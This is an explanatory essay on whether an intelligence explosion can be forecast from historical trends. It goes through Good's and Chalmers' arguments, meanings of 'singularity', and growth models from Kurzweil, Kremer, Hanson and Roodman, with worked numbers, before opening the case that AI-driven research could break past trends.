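# Can an intelligence explosion be predicted from past technological trends, and what might slow it?

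## What an intelligence explosion is, and two ways to predict one from the past

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems improving their successors. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea and made the standard argument for it in the mid-twentieth century. People have since disagreed about whether one is possible, when it might happen, and what historical evidence could support it. Some writers extend past trends in computing, population or economic output. Others study AI research and ask what would happen if machines took it over. Still others expect economic and social obstacles to slow the process.

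### Good's argument

Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. He gave a fuller version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Suppose engineers build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine can design better machines than human engineers can. Since human engineers designed it, it can design a machine better than itself. Each successor can do the same, so human intelligence falls far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make. Good added the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. Many later quotations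 drop this proviso, but the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) kept it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

Good's argument includes no dates or rates. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong because he misjudged how hard the first machine would be to build, but his reasoning about what happens afterwards does not depend on that estimate.

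In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as numbered premises so that a critic could see which one to deny. The premises are that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, that soon after there will be AI more intelligent than any human, and that soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument depends most on the last step, which assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

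The thesis could fail. Chalmers imagines a point past which a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains would compound to only about 21%, however many generations followed, so a feedback loop does not guarantee an explosion. If every generation instead gained 10%, intelligence would explode, multiplying by 117 in fifty generations.

Chalmers also qualifies every premise with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of desire to continue, or active prevention. His time limits are also loose, since "soon after" can mean decades. A reader could accept the entire argument and still expect the process to be slow, or expect someone to stop it.

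### Three things called "singularity"

Many writers call Good's explosion "the singularity", which is confusing because others use the word for something else. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found at least nine meanings in the literature and sorted them into three main groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already distinguished the same three in 2007 and given each a modest and a strong form.

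Accelerating change is the claim that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so people who expect the future to bring only as much change as the past will underestimate it. The strong form of the claim says that change follows smooth curves, which forecasters can use to predict when future inventions, including AI, will arrive. The best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who proposed the law of accelerating returns.

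Vinge used "singularity" to mean a prediction horizon. Once minds more capable than human ones drive events, humans can no longer forecast reliably, and Vinge reported that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of this claim with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To predict its moves, a person would have to play chess as well as it did.

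An intelligence explosion is the loop I. J. Good described, in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines. Its strong form requires each improvement in intelligence to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. This condition comes from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction grows if each fission sets off more than one other on average.

Yudkowsky's main point is that the modest claims support one another while the strong ones contradict one another. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person claims to see past the prediction horizon and also assumes that the new minds won't change the pace of chip development. Evidence for one kind of singularity can therefore be worthless as evidence for another. Decades of steadily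 improving chips support accelerating change but do little to show that Good's loop would run.

The paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* requires any singularity claim to include three things: a quantity that grows, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. "Accelerated" needs a definition because people use the word for several kinds of growth that lead to very different futures.

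### The shapes of growth

Let some quantity, say computing power per dollar, start at 1. Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, so its doubling time is constant. In super-exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth, also called an S-curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The table gives a calculated example of each type except general super-exponential growth. In every column, the quantity reaches 2, or very nearly 2, in year two.

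| Year | Linear (adds 0.5 a year) | Exponential (doubles every 2 years) | Hyperbolic (doublings take 2, 1, 0.5... years) | Logistic (ceiling of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | infinite | 3.9 |
| 10 | 6 | 32 | – | 24 |
| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | – | 91 |

The hyperbolic column reaches infinity because its doubling times (2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 years and so on) add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Shrinking doubling times do not always have this effect. If they were 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 years and so on, their sum would grow without limit, so the quantity would be finite on every date, though soon enormous.

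Sandberg describes a family of models in which the stock of knowledge, X, grows at the rate dX/dt = gX^φ, where g is a positive constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Growth is exponential when φ equals 1 and slower than exponential when φ is below 1. When φ is above 1, X reaches infinity in finite time. The hyperbolic column of the table is the case φ = 2.

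Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg compares the infinities in growth models with those in theories of gravity, which mark the limits of where the theory applies. An infinity in a growth model probably means that some factor missing from the equations becomes dominant near the predicted date.

Forecasters usually draw such series on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount. Exponential growth appears there as a straight line, hyperbolic growth bends upward, and logistic growth flattens. A forecaster who extends a straight line on this chart is therefore predicting that growth will continue at the same percentage rate. The result may be startling, like 1,024 in year twenty, but the forecaster has not predicted an intelligence explosion, which requires the line to bend upward.

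A linear trend can still predict when an important event will happen. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from far below. Observers notice little for a long time. Then the machines pass through the narrow human range and beyond it, which surprises everyone even though nothing has accelerated.

The pattern of 2, 1 and 0.5 years comes from an argument that Chalmers calls the speed explosion and traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and a short version by Yudkowsky in 1996. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of design work. Once the designers are themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling makes them twice as fast, so they finish the next two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months. Each doubling still takes two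 years of the designers' own working time, but growth in calendar time is hyperbolic. A speed explosion is logically separate from an intelligence explosion, since faster machines aren't necessarily more intelligent, but the two would reinforce each other.

### Two ways of arguing from the past

One method is to fit a curve. The forecaster picks a historical series, chooses a formula, finds the constants that bring it closest to the data, and uses the fitted formula to calculate later values. The forecaster doesn't need to know why the series rose, but the method works only if whatever made it rise continues to operate in the same way.

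The other method is to measure a mechanism. Here the forecaster writes down what causes what, uses past data to estimate how strong each cause is, and then runs the equations forward under conditions that may never have held before. Solomonoff's model of AI progress, as Sandberg restates it, is a small example. Let C be the size of the computer science community, counting humans and equivalent machines together, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on AI. Two equations link them:

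dC/dt = R·x

(1/x)·dx/dt = A·C

Spending buys machine researchers, and a larger research community improves computers faster. The constant A is based only on experience with human researchers. Sandberg assumes that they double computing power per dollar every four years, which makes A about 0.17. Both C and x start at 1, when machines first match human researchers. If R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at initial prices would add as many machine researchers as there are human ones, the model reaches infinity in under five years. If R is 0.1, it takes about eleven years, and if R is 0.01, a little over twenty-one. The historical trend in this example is an ordinary exponential, and the acceleration comes entirely from the assumption that machines join the researchers who produce it.

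Vinge used both methods. He relied largely on the steady improvement of hardware to predict when greater-than-human intelligence would arrive, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. To predict what would happen next, he reasoned from a feedback loop in which more intelligent designers would create still more intelligent ones in even less time. Chalmers doubted that hardware trends could date the arrival, because he thought the main bottleneck in AI was software. Hardware trends do not show how close anyone is to finding the right algorithms.

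Sandberg thinks that fitting curves to historical data can probably neither support nor dispute an intelligence explosion. Fitting a long-run curve assumes that a large process is already under way, but Good's loop starts only when machines do the designing, and people produced nearly all of the historical record. This is a strong objection to inferring the loop from the curve. It also means that a century without an upward bend would not show that the loop cannot work.

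Measuring a mechanism also has a weakness, because small differences in the equations can decide the result. In two of the models Sandberg reviews, knowledge X grows at the rates X(1 + log X) and X(1 + (log X)²). If X starts at 1 in both, then at time 1 it is 5.6 in the first and 4.7 in the second. By time 1.5 it has reached about 33 in the first and passed a million in the second, where it becomes infinite shortly afterwards. An observer with data only up to time 1 would have picked the wrong model as the faster one. Solomonoff's model has a similar weakness, because it leaves out the possibility that new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Later writers account for this by measuring r, the returns to research effort.

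### From invention to economic effect

Arguments about an intelligence explosion often treat four stages of progress as one. In the first, invention, someone builds a working system. This advances the frontier, the best technology in existence, even if only the maker can use the system. In the second, laboratory use, the maker's staff use the system for further research. In the third, adoption, other people and firms start using it. The fourth, economic effect, is the resulting change in output, wages or prices.

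The gaps between these stages can be long. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model that writes research code well. The laboratory's engineers may start using it the same afternoon, but an insurance company may need a year to test it, sign a contract and retrain its staff. Several more years may pass before any gain appears in national statistics.

Good's loop involves only invention and laboratory use. It doesn't depend on the insurance company buying anything, although in practice a laboratory may need revenue from customers to pay for its computers, so slow adoption could still slow research. The historical series also measure different stages. Computing power per dollar tracks invention, while world output tracks economic effect, so a flat output series is weak evidence about what is happening inside a laboratory.

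Chalmers also argues that programming skill could plausibly amplify itself, since better programmers can write better programming systems. He argues that most of what people care about, from curing disease to being happy, does not amplify itself and would grow explosively only to the extent that it rises with something that does. Vinge thought that technology without superhuman minds would produce a glut of riches "never properly absorbed", which is a point about adoption more than invention.

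The debate has three main positions. Some writers extrapolate from the long record of computing, population and output, which they say already shows growth speeding up, and they expect the same curve to lead to a break in history within decades. Others start from the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. They argue that an explosion would start only once AI systems do AI research, and would start then if each improvement brought the next one sooner. A third group, which includes the futurist Max More, expects costs, habits, institutions, laws and physical limits, some of them not yet identified, to keep invention or adoption much slower than the other two groups expect.

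## The case that past trends point to an explosion

Computing has become cheaper at a rising rate for about a century, and the world economy has grown at a rising rate over the past several thousand years. Ray Kurzweil extrapolates the computing trend. The economists Michael Kremer and Robin Hanson, and David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, studied population and output over thousands or even millions of years. None of these series measures machine intelligence, so forecasting an intelligence explosion from them takes a further step. Hanson and Roodman take it by suggesting that intelligent machines could make economic growth speed up again. Kremer wanted to explain the past and made no such forecast.

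### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explains accelerating change by the fact that people use each generation of tools to build the next one. He gave the mathematics in a written exchange with Max More, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002). Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. With C₁ and C₂ as constants, Kurzweil assumes that

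V = C₁·W

dW/dt = C₂·V

Twice the knowledge gives twice the computing power per dollar, and twice the computing power adds to knowledge twice as fast. If W is knowledge and C₁ and C₂ are constants, then dW/dt = C₁C₂·W. In this model, knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially, as in Moore's law.

Kurzweil then adds that people spend more on computing every year. Suppose spending N starts at 1 and grows exponentially at rate n. The computing available for discovery is now N·V, and the equation for knowledge becomes

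dW/dt = C₁C₂·e^(nt)·W

The growth rate of knowledge, C₁C₂·e^(nt), now itself grows exponentially. If W₀ is the knowledge at the start, the solution is W = W₀·exp[(C₁C₂/n)(e^(nt) − 1)]. This double exponential grows faster than any ordinary exponential but remains finite at any finite time.

Kurzweil's final printed formula contains an algebra error. His starting equations produce the double exponential he describes, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. But he printed V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t). The exponents multiply, so this reduces to Ca times a constant raised to the power t², and its growth rate rises only linearly.

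For evidence, Kurzweil collected the speed and price of calculating machines throughout the twentieth century. He reported that computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2002. His fitted curve for the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year y is

10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

This gives one calculation about every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second in 2000. The doubling time on the curve falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, roughly as he said.

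To predict dates from the curve, he estimated the computing power of a human brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He assumed ten billion brains for the whole human race.

| Computing power | For $1,000 | For one cent |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 2023 | 2037 |
| All human brains | 2049 | 2059 |

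These dates follow from his curve, and errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power change them less than one might expect. If a brain needs a thousand times more computing than he thought, the date when $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing moves from 2023 to 2032. The acceleration also has little effect on that date. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of 1.2 years, the date would be around 2028. The acceleration affects the later dates much more. With the same steady doubling, $1,000 would buy the computing power of all human brains in about 2068 instead of 2049.

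Kurzweil wrote that hardware alone would be "an extremely fast calculator", and he expected the software to come from copying the brain's methods. He reported that researchers had already modelled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he expected them to finish by 2029. He also expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. He predicted the singularity for around 2045, using the word to mean a break in human history as people merge with their machines, not an intelligence explosion. He kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

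### Successive S-curves

Any particular technology eventually reaches a limit, but Kurzweil (2001), in an essay also called *The Singularity*, argued that computing keeps improving because new methods replace old ones. He counted Moore's law, which describes integrated circuits, as only the fifth method to bring exponential growth to computing, after electromechanical calculators and machines built from relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum, and then transistors replaced them. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking in about twelve years and three-dimensional circuits to follow. In *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), he describes each technology's life cycle as an S-curve.

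A chain of S-curves can add up to an exponential. Suppose each technology improves a thousandfold before levelling off, and a successor takes over every twenty years. Computing power then doubles every two years on average, as long as successors keep arriving. Growth accelerates only if successors arrive at shorter and shorter intervals, or if each improves by more than the last. Kurzweil infers from four past transitions that another will come when needed. Those transitions are reasonable evidence that a limit on transistors need not be a limit on computing, but they don't explain why a replacement should be ready on time.

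Kurzweil also claims that the trend is very hard to disturb. He told More that two world wars and the Cold War didn't slow it, and that the Great Depression appears as a slight dip, after which the economy returned to where it would have been anyway. He expects the trend to continue despite cultural resistance too. If such large shocks made no difference, whatever drives the curve probably doesn't depend on particular governments or companies. But governments at war were paying for faster computers, so the wars are a poor test of what would happen if governments tried to slow computing down.

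The most striking form of the law concerns progress in general. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Smooth doubling would give closer to 15,000 years. His figure matches a calculation that applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade. This discrepancy hardly matters compared with the larger problem that progress in general, unlike computing power per dollar, has no unit of measurement.

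### Does knowledge grow in proportion to computing power?

The double exponential depends on the assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing available, and Kurzweil's own figures count against it. In his model, the growth rate of computing power per dollar equals C₁C₂·N, where N is spending on computing, so the growth rate should rise in proportion to spending. On his fitted curve, the growth rate rose 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000, so spending should have done the same. Kurzweil put spending at about a trillion dollars a year by 2002, which would mean roughly $300 billion a year in 1900, when the machines in his data were mechanical. Actual spending must have risen far more than 3.4-fold, so each unit of computing must have added much less to knowledge at the end of the century than at the beginning.

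The model can allow for this by making knowledge grow at a rate proportional to (N·V)^a, where a is less than 1, so that doubling the computing less than doubles the rate of discovery. If spending still grows exponentially at rate n, the growth rate of V eventually settles at a constant an/(1 − a) instead of rising forever. With a equal to one half, for example, spending that grows by 10% a year produces computing power per dollar that also grows by 10% a year. Even slightly diminishing returns to computing therefore make long-run growth exponential rather than double exponential.

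The roboticist Hans Moravec thought Kurzweil was too pessimistic. He argued that independent innovations multiply one another's effects. A better sorting method might halve the calculations a task needs, a better chip layout might double the calculations from the same number of circuits, and a better manufacturing method might fit twice as many circuits into the same space. Together, these would make computing eight times as powerful. If W counts such innovations, computing power V grows like e^W rather than in proportion to W. Then dW/dt = e^W, and both quantities reach infinity at a finite date.

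Moravec conceded that innovations don't multiply perfectly, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He and Kurzweil agreed that the true relationship between computing power (V) and knowledge (W) lay somewhere between V = C₁W and V = e^W. But Moravec found that assumptions much weaker than V = e^W, such as V = e^√W, still lead to infinity in finite time. Kurzweil found that the same happens if computing power per dollar and spending both rise in proportion to knowledge, because total computing then rises with W².

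Any power of W above 1, even 1.01, would be enough to produce a mathematical singularity, as in Sandberg's models of knowledge. Kurzweil concluded that a rather subtle difference in assumptions separates a very fast surge from a singularity. He is right about the equations, but we can't use them to predict which to expect until someone can measure W.

One way to measure the flow of innovations is to use Moravec's unit, an innovation that doubles computing power. On Kurzweil's curve, the world made about 0.24 of these a year in 1900 and 0.83 a year in 2000. Over the same century, computing power per dollar rose about 250 trillion-fold. If computing power produced knowledge roughly in proportion, the flow of innovations would have risen by at least that much.

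Kurzweil's data therefore support a long and somewhat accelerating trend, but they don't support his explanation of it. The model also omits people, who designed every machine in his data set. Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years, compared with a doubling time of one year for processors.

### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) explained acceleration by combining two old ideas about population. Thomas Malthus argued that the available technology limits population, because population grows when there is more food. The economist Simon Kuznets argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. This effect is powerful because ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. A better plough takes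 as much work to invent for a thousand farmers as for a million.

Let A be the level of technology and p the population. With a fixed amount of land, output is A·p^α, where α is below 1 because each extra worker has less land to use. Income per person is then A·p^(α−1), which falls as population grows. In the simplest version of the model, population adjusts instantly to keep income per person at a fixed level. If α is two thirds, doubling A lets the same land support eight times as many people at that income.

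Kremer next assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are. The growth rate of technology is then g·p, where g measures research productivity per person. Since population follows technology, its growth rate is

(1/p)·dp/dt = [g/(1 − α)]·p

Population therefore grows hyperbolically, meaning that its growth rate is proportional to its size. If technology had improved at a constant rate instead, population would have grown exponentially, and its growth rate would not have depended on its size.

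Kremer's data run from a million years ago to 1990. Each growth rate below is an average from that date to the next one in his series, and the doubling times are calculated from these rates.

| Year | Population | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 233,000 years |
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.034% | 2,060 years |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 1,240 years |
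| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 120 years |
| 1960 | 3 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |

When he regressed growth on population, the growth rate was about half a percentage point per year higher for each extra billion people, and the estimated rate at zero population was almost exactly zero, as the model requires.

Two series that both rise over time tend to correlate whatever the cause, so Kremer looked for a separate test. He compared societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those with more land, and so more people at the start, had faster technological change. This test is more persuasive than a comparison of modern countries, which can borrow one another's ideas. Belgium, for example, had fewer people than Zaire but could use inventions from everywhere.

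The simple model also assumes that technology makes further technology easier to produce, with no diminishing returns. Kremer relaxed this assumption with an equation from the economist Charles Jones, dA/dt = g·p^ψ·A^φ, where ψ (psi) measures how research output rises with population and φ (phi) how it rises with existing technology. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, meaning that a constant population improves technology by a smaller percentage each year. Kremer combined the long-run population record with modern growth rates and obtained φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5. Growth can therefore accelerate for many thousands of years despite diminishing returns to knowledge, as long as better technology keeps increasing the population.

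It has recently stopped doing so. In the simple version of Kremer's model, population grows to infinity, much as the electrical engineers Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had projected, presumably in jest, for 13 November 2026. Kremer's fuller version avoids this because once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person rises, and at high incomes people have fewer children. With his values for φ and ψ, technology grows in the long run at twice the rate of population, so it stops growing if population does.

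Kremer's work therefore strongly supports a feedback loop in the past but, taken alone, gives reason to expect the loop to fade. Machines that could do the work of inventors would change that, because a richer society can build more machines even if it doesn't have more children.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) interprets the same long history as a few periods of steady growth with sharp changes between them. He uses a series of 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces, covering two million years. Most of the estimates come from the economic historian Brad De Long. Those for the distant past are really population estimates, since most people lived near subsistence.

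Each growth mode is an exponential with its own doubling time. The faster mode starts as a tiny part of the economy and eventually dominates it. Hanson combined the modes with a formula that allows each transition to be abrupt or gradual. If x is the output of the old economy and y is the output of the new one, total product is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). A high value of a means that the new economy replaces the old, as farming replaced hunting when the two competed for land. A value near zero means that the two economies help each other grow, and the change is slow. Hanson found this gradual pattern in the transition to industry, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and better factories improved farming.

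| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 150-fold |

The entry for hunting compares hunting with the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. The doubling time for industry is shorter than the economy's actual doubling time of about fifteen years because, in this model, the gradual shift from farming was only half complete when Hanson wrote.

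If the next mode speeds growth up by as much as one of these three did, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date when that mode would begin is harder to estimate. Hanson considered several measures of how long a mode lasts. One gave 2067, 2075 and 2120, and another gave 2072 but also 1976 and 1996, which had already passed. To illustrate the speed, he imagined a new mode that became noticeable in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had from two million BC to 2040.

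Hanson revised the forecast several times. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an online post from June 1998, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he gave a doubling time in days and added that the data only "weakly" suggest it. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he wrote of an economy that doubles every month or faster. The estimates vary because there have been only two transitions between economic modes, or three if brain growth counts. All of them imply much faster growth than anything in the industrial era.

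Hanson's simplest explanation for why new growth modes appear is the scale of the economy. Some modes may be impossible until the economy is large, dense or technically advanced enough. Alternatively, a larger economy may make more attempts to find a new mode and so succeed sooner. Both accounts explain why farmers didn't invent industry in 4000 BC, but they don't guarantee that another mode exists. Hanson says the economy may instead be approaching fundamental limits.

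He had also worked out what fast growth would require in economic terms. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) uses "singularity" for extremely rapid growth in consumption. He treats growth as a market for investment, in which technology determines how much investment projects return and human patience determines how much people save. His model contains s, the share of capital that people devote to making more capital, and i, the share of an investment's return that the investor keeps while the rest benefits others. With his standard assumption about people's attitude to risk, the equations give

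total growth = s × (discount rate − population growth) ÷ (i − s)

The discount rate is the rate at which people value the future less than the present. For 1995, Hanson assumed a discount rate of 3%, population growth of 1.4%, i of 50% and s of 34%, which gives growth of 3.4% a year. Growth becomes explosive as s approaches i. It would be about 14% if s rose to 45%, and 78% if s rose to 49%. Hanson estimated that the ratio of s to i rose from 13% in 1750 to 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. If that trend continued, the ratio would be near 100% around 2150.

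A single invention could bring this forward only if it raised the return on the least profitable project that investors still think worth funding. If it made just a few kinds of project very profitable, investors would compete to start them early, which would use up most of the extra profit. Bottlenecks also limit the effect of a single invention. Free electricity generation, for example, would change little in the short term, because most of what consumers pay for electricity covers delivery.

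Hanson thought that no technology so far had met the condition, and he asked anyone who predicts a sudden explosion to explain in ordinary economic terms why their technology would meet it. A machine able to do most human jobs is the obvious candidate, because nearly every project uses labour. In a separate model of machine intelligence, which a reader quotes on Overcoming Bias, Hanson found that economic growth would jump from 4.3% to 45% a year, doubling world product every eighteen months.

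### Roodman's model of world output

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) first considered it reasonable to forecast that world economic growth would settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poor countries that catch up with rich ones will slow down too. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called such reasoning an inside view, because it relies on the details of the case. They recommended checking it against an outside view, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Roodman's outside view was the history of world output since 10,000 BC.

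Roodman's model builds on the equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), in which y is world output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth. The equation has the same form as Sandberg's for the growth of knowledge, so output reaches infinity at a finite date whenever B is positive. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about 68% as long.

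World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. By this rule alone, the next doubling would take thirteen years and the one after that nine, and the series would reach infinity around 2060. Roodman's full model gives an earlier date because it predicts faster growth than the world has recently had.

Roodman also added randomness to his model, using mathematics that economists apply to share prices. In each short interval, output changes by its expected growth plus a random shock, and the effects carry forward. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), one of twenty simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC explodes by 3000 BC, while some have still not exploded by AD 5000. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. The model put the chance that output would never explode at about 1 in 10^69, although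 Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion merely possible.

"Explosion" here means economic output becoming infinite, which Roodman doesn't expect. In reality, innovations take time to spread, which alone would prevent infinite output but still allow enormous growth. In a version of his model where the economy uses up natural resources, output collapses instead of exploding. He reads the model as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow or shrink sharply, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of sharp growth.

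Roodman's argument rests mainly on economic theory. In standard growth models, labour, machinery, skills and technology produce output, and people invest some of that output in more machinery and skills. The economist Robert Solow assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate, which his model doesn't explain, and found that the economy settles into steady growth. Roodman asks what happens if people can also invest in technology and labour.

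In his example, an economy starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to add one unit to every input. Doubling the ordinary inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to four units. The next generation can invest four times as much. The table continues the example for one more generation and compares it with an economy in which technology stays fixed.

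| Generation | Each input | Output | Output if technology is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

Output doubles each generation if technology is fixed, but it multiplies by 4, then by 9, then by 49 if technology grows with everything else. Roodman concludes that constant growth appears in models of this kind only when economists assume it. Growth can accelerate even if ideas are getting harder to find, because a larger economy can put more resources into finding them.

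The best evidence against an explosion is that growth in rich countries has been steady. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, with little sign of acceleration. Roodman accepts that this conflicts with his projection but argues that theory does not explain it well. Population growth is the most natural source of steady progress, but in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. The steady period may be a pause in a longer acceleration or the start of a lasting slowdown.

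Recent work on productivity questions the assumption that a higher level of technology makes the next improvement larger. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found the same pattern across countries and periods, and that professional forecasts fit it too. If this is right, higher levels of technology have not steadily led to larger improvements, even over long periods in which economies became much richer.

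But Philippon also found that yearly gains in productivity became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. His results fit Roodman's smooth curve badly and fit Hanson's picture of occasional jumps better.

### Why another acceleration needs no new kind of cause

These writers' curves can't all be right. Kurzweil's never reaches infinity, Roodman's does, and Hanson's consists of long steady stretches with sudden breaks. Researchers also disagree about how to judge the fits, as in the online discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. But all three rely on the fact that growth has sped up enormously before, which is true whichever curve is chosen.

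A forecaster in 6000 BC who extrapolated hunting-era growth would have missed the faster growth that came with farming, and one in 1700 who extrapolated farming-era growth would have missed the faster growth that came with industry. Hanson remarks that correct predictions of those changes would have seemed as fantastic at the time as his own does now. Expecting growth to stay near its present rate is therefore also a strong claim, because it assumes that a process that has accelerated repeatedly has now stopped accelerating.

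The past accelerations also have explanations that don't require a unique event. Kremer's is that more people have more ideas. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) explains the Industrial Revolution by treating invention as the combination or modification of existing goods. Ten goods can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so the possibilities grow faster than the number of goods. A long, slow accumulation of goods can therefore end in a sudden takeoff without any change in how people invent.

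The argument gives good reason to doubt confident forecasts of steady growth. It is a much weaker guide to when growth might accelerate, and it doesn't show that the next acceleration, if there is one, must come from machines that improve themselves. Its main difficulty is that for most of history more output meant more people and so more inventors, but rich societies now have fewer children. The pattern can resume only if something other than births turns output into inventors. AI systems that do research could do this, but we can't use data on harvests and populations to estimate how much each additional system would speed up progress. That estimate has to come from studying AI research.

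## The case that a feedback loop in AI research would cause one

People have done nearly all AI research so far, and laboratories can hire only a limited number of them. Writers who expect an intelligence explosion from a feedback loop think this limit will disappear once AI systems can do the research. They therefore use history only to measure how much progress extra research effort has produced, not to project the past rate of progress forward.

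### Why the trend would break

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the basic argument by comparing growth rates. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount humans can do. Each year, developers use about 4.5 times as much computing for their largest training runs, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Improvements after training may add another factor of three.

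Growth like this has little effect on total research while machines do a tiny part of the work. Suppose human researchers do 100 units of work a year, growing by 4% annually, and machines do 0.1 units, growing tenfold annually. Total research then grows by 5% in the first year, 13% in the second and 80% in the third. In the fourth it grows more than fivefold. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the first two years would have missed this acceleration, even though human and machine work each grew at a constant rate.

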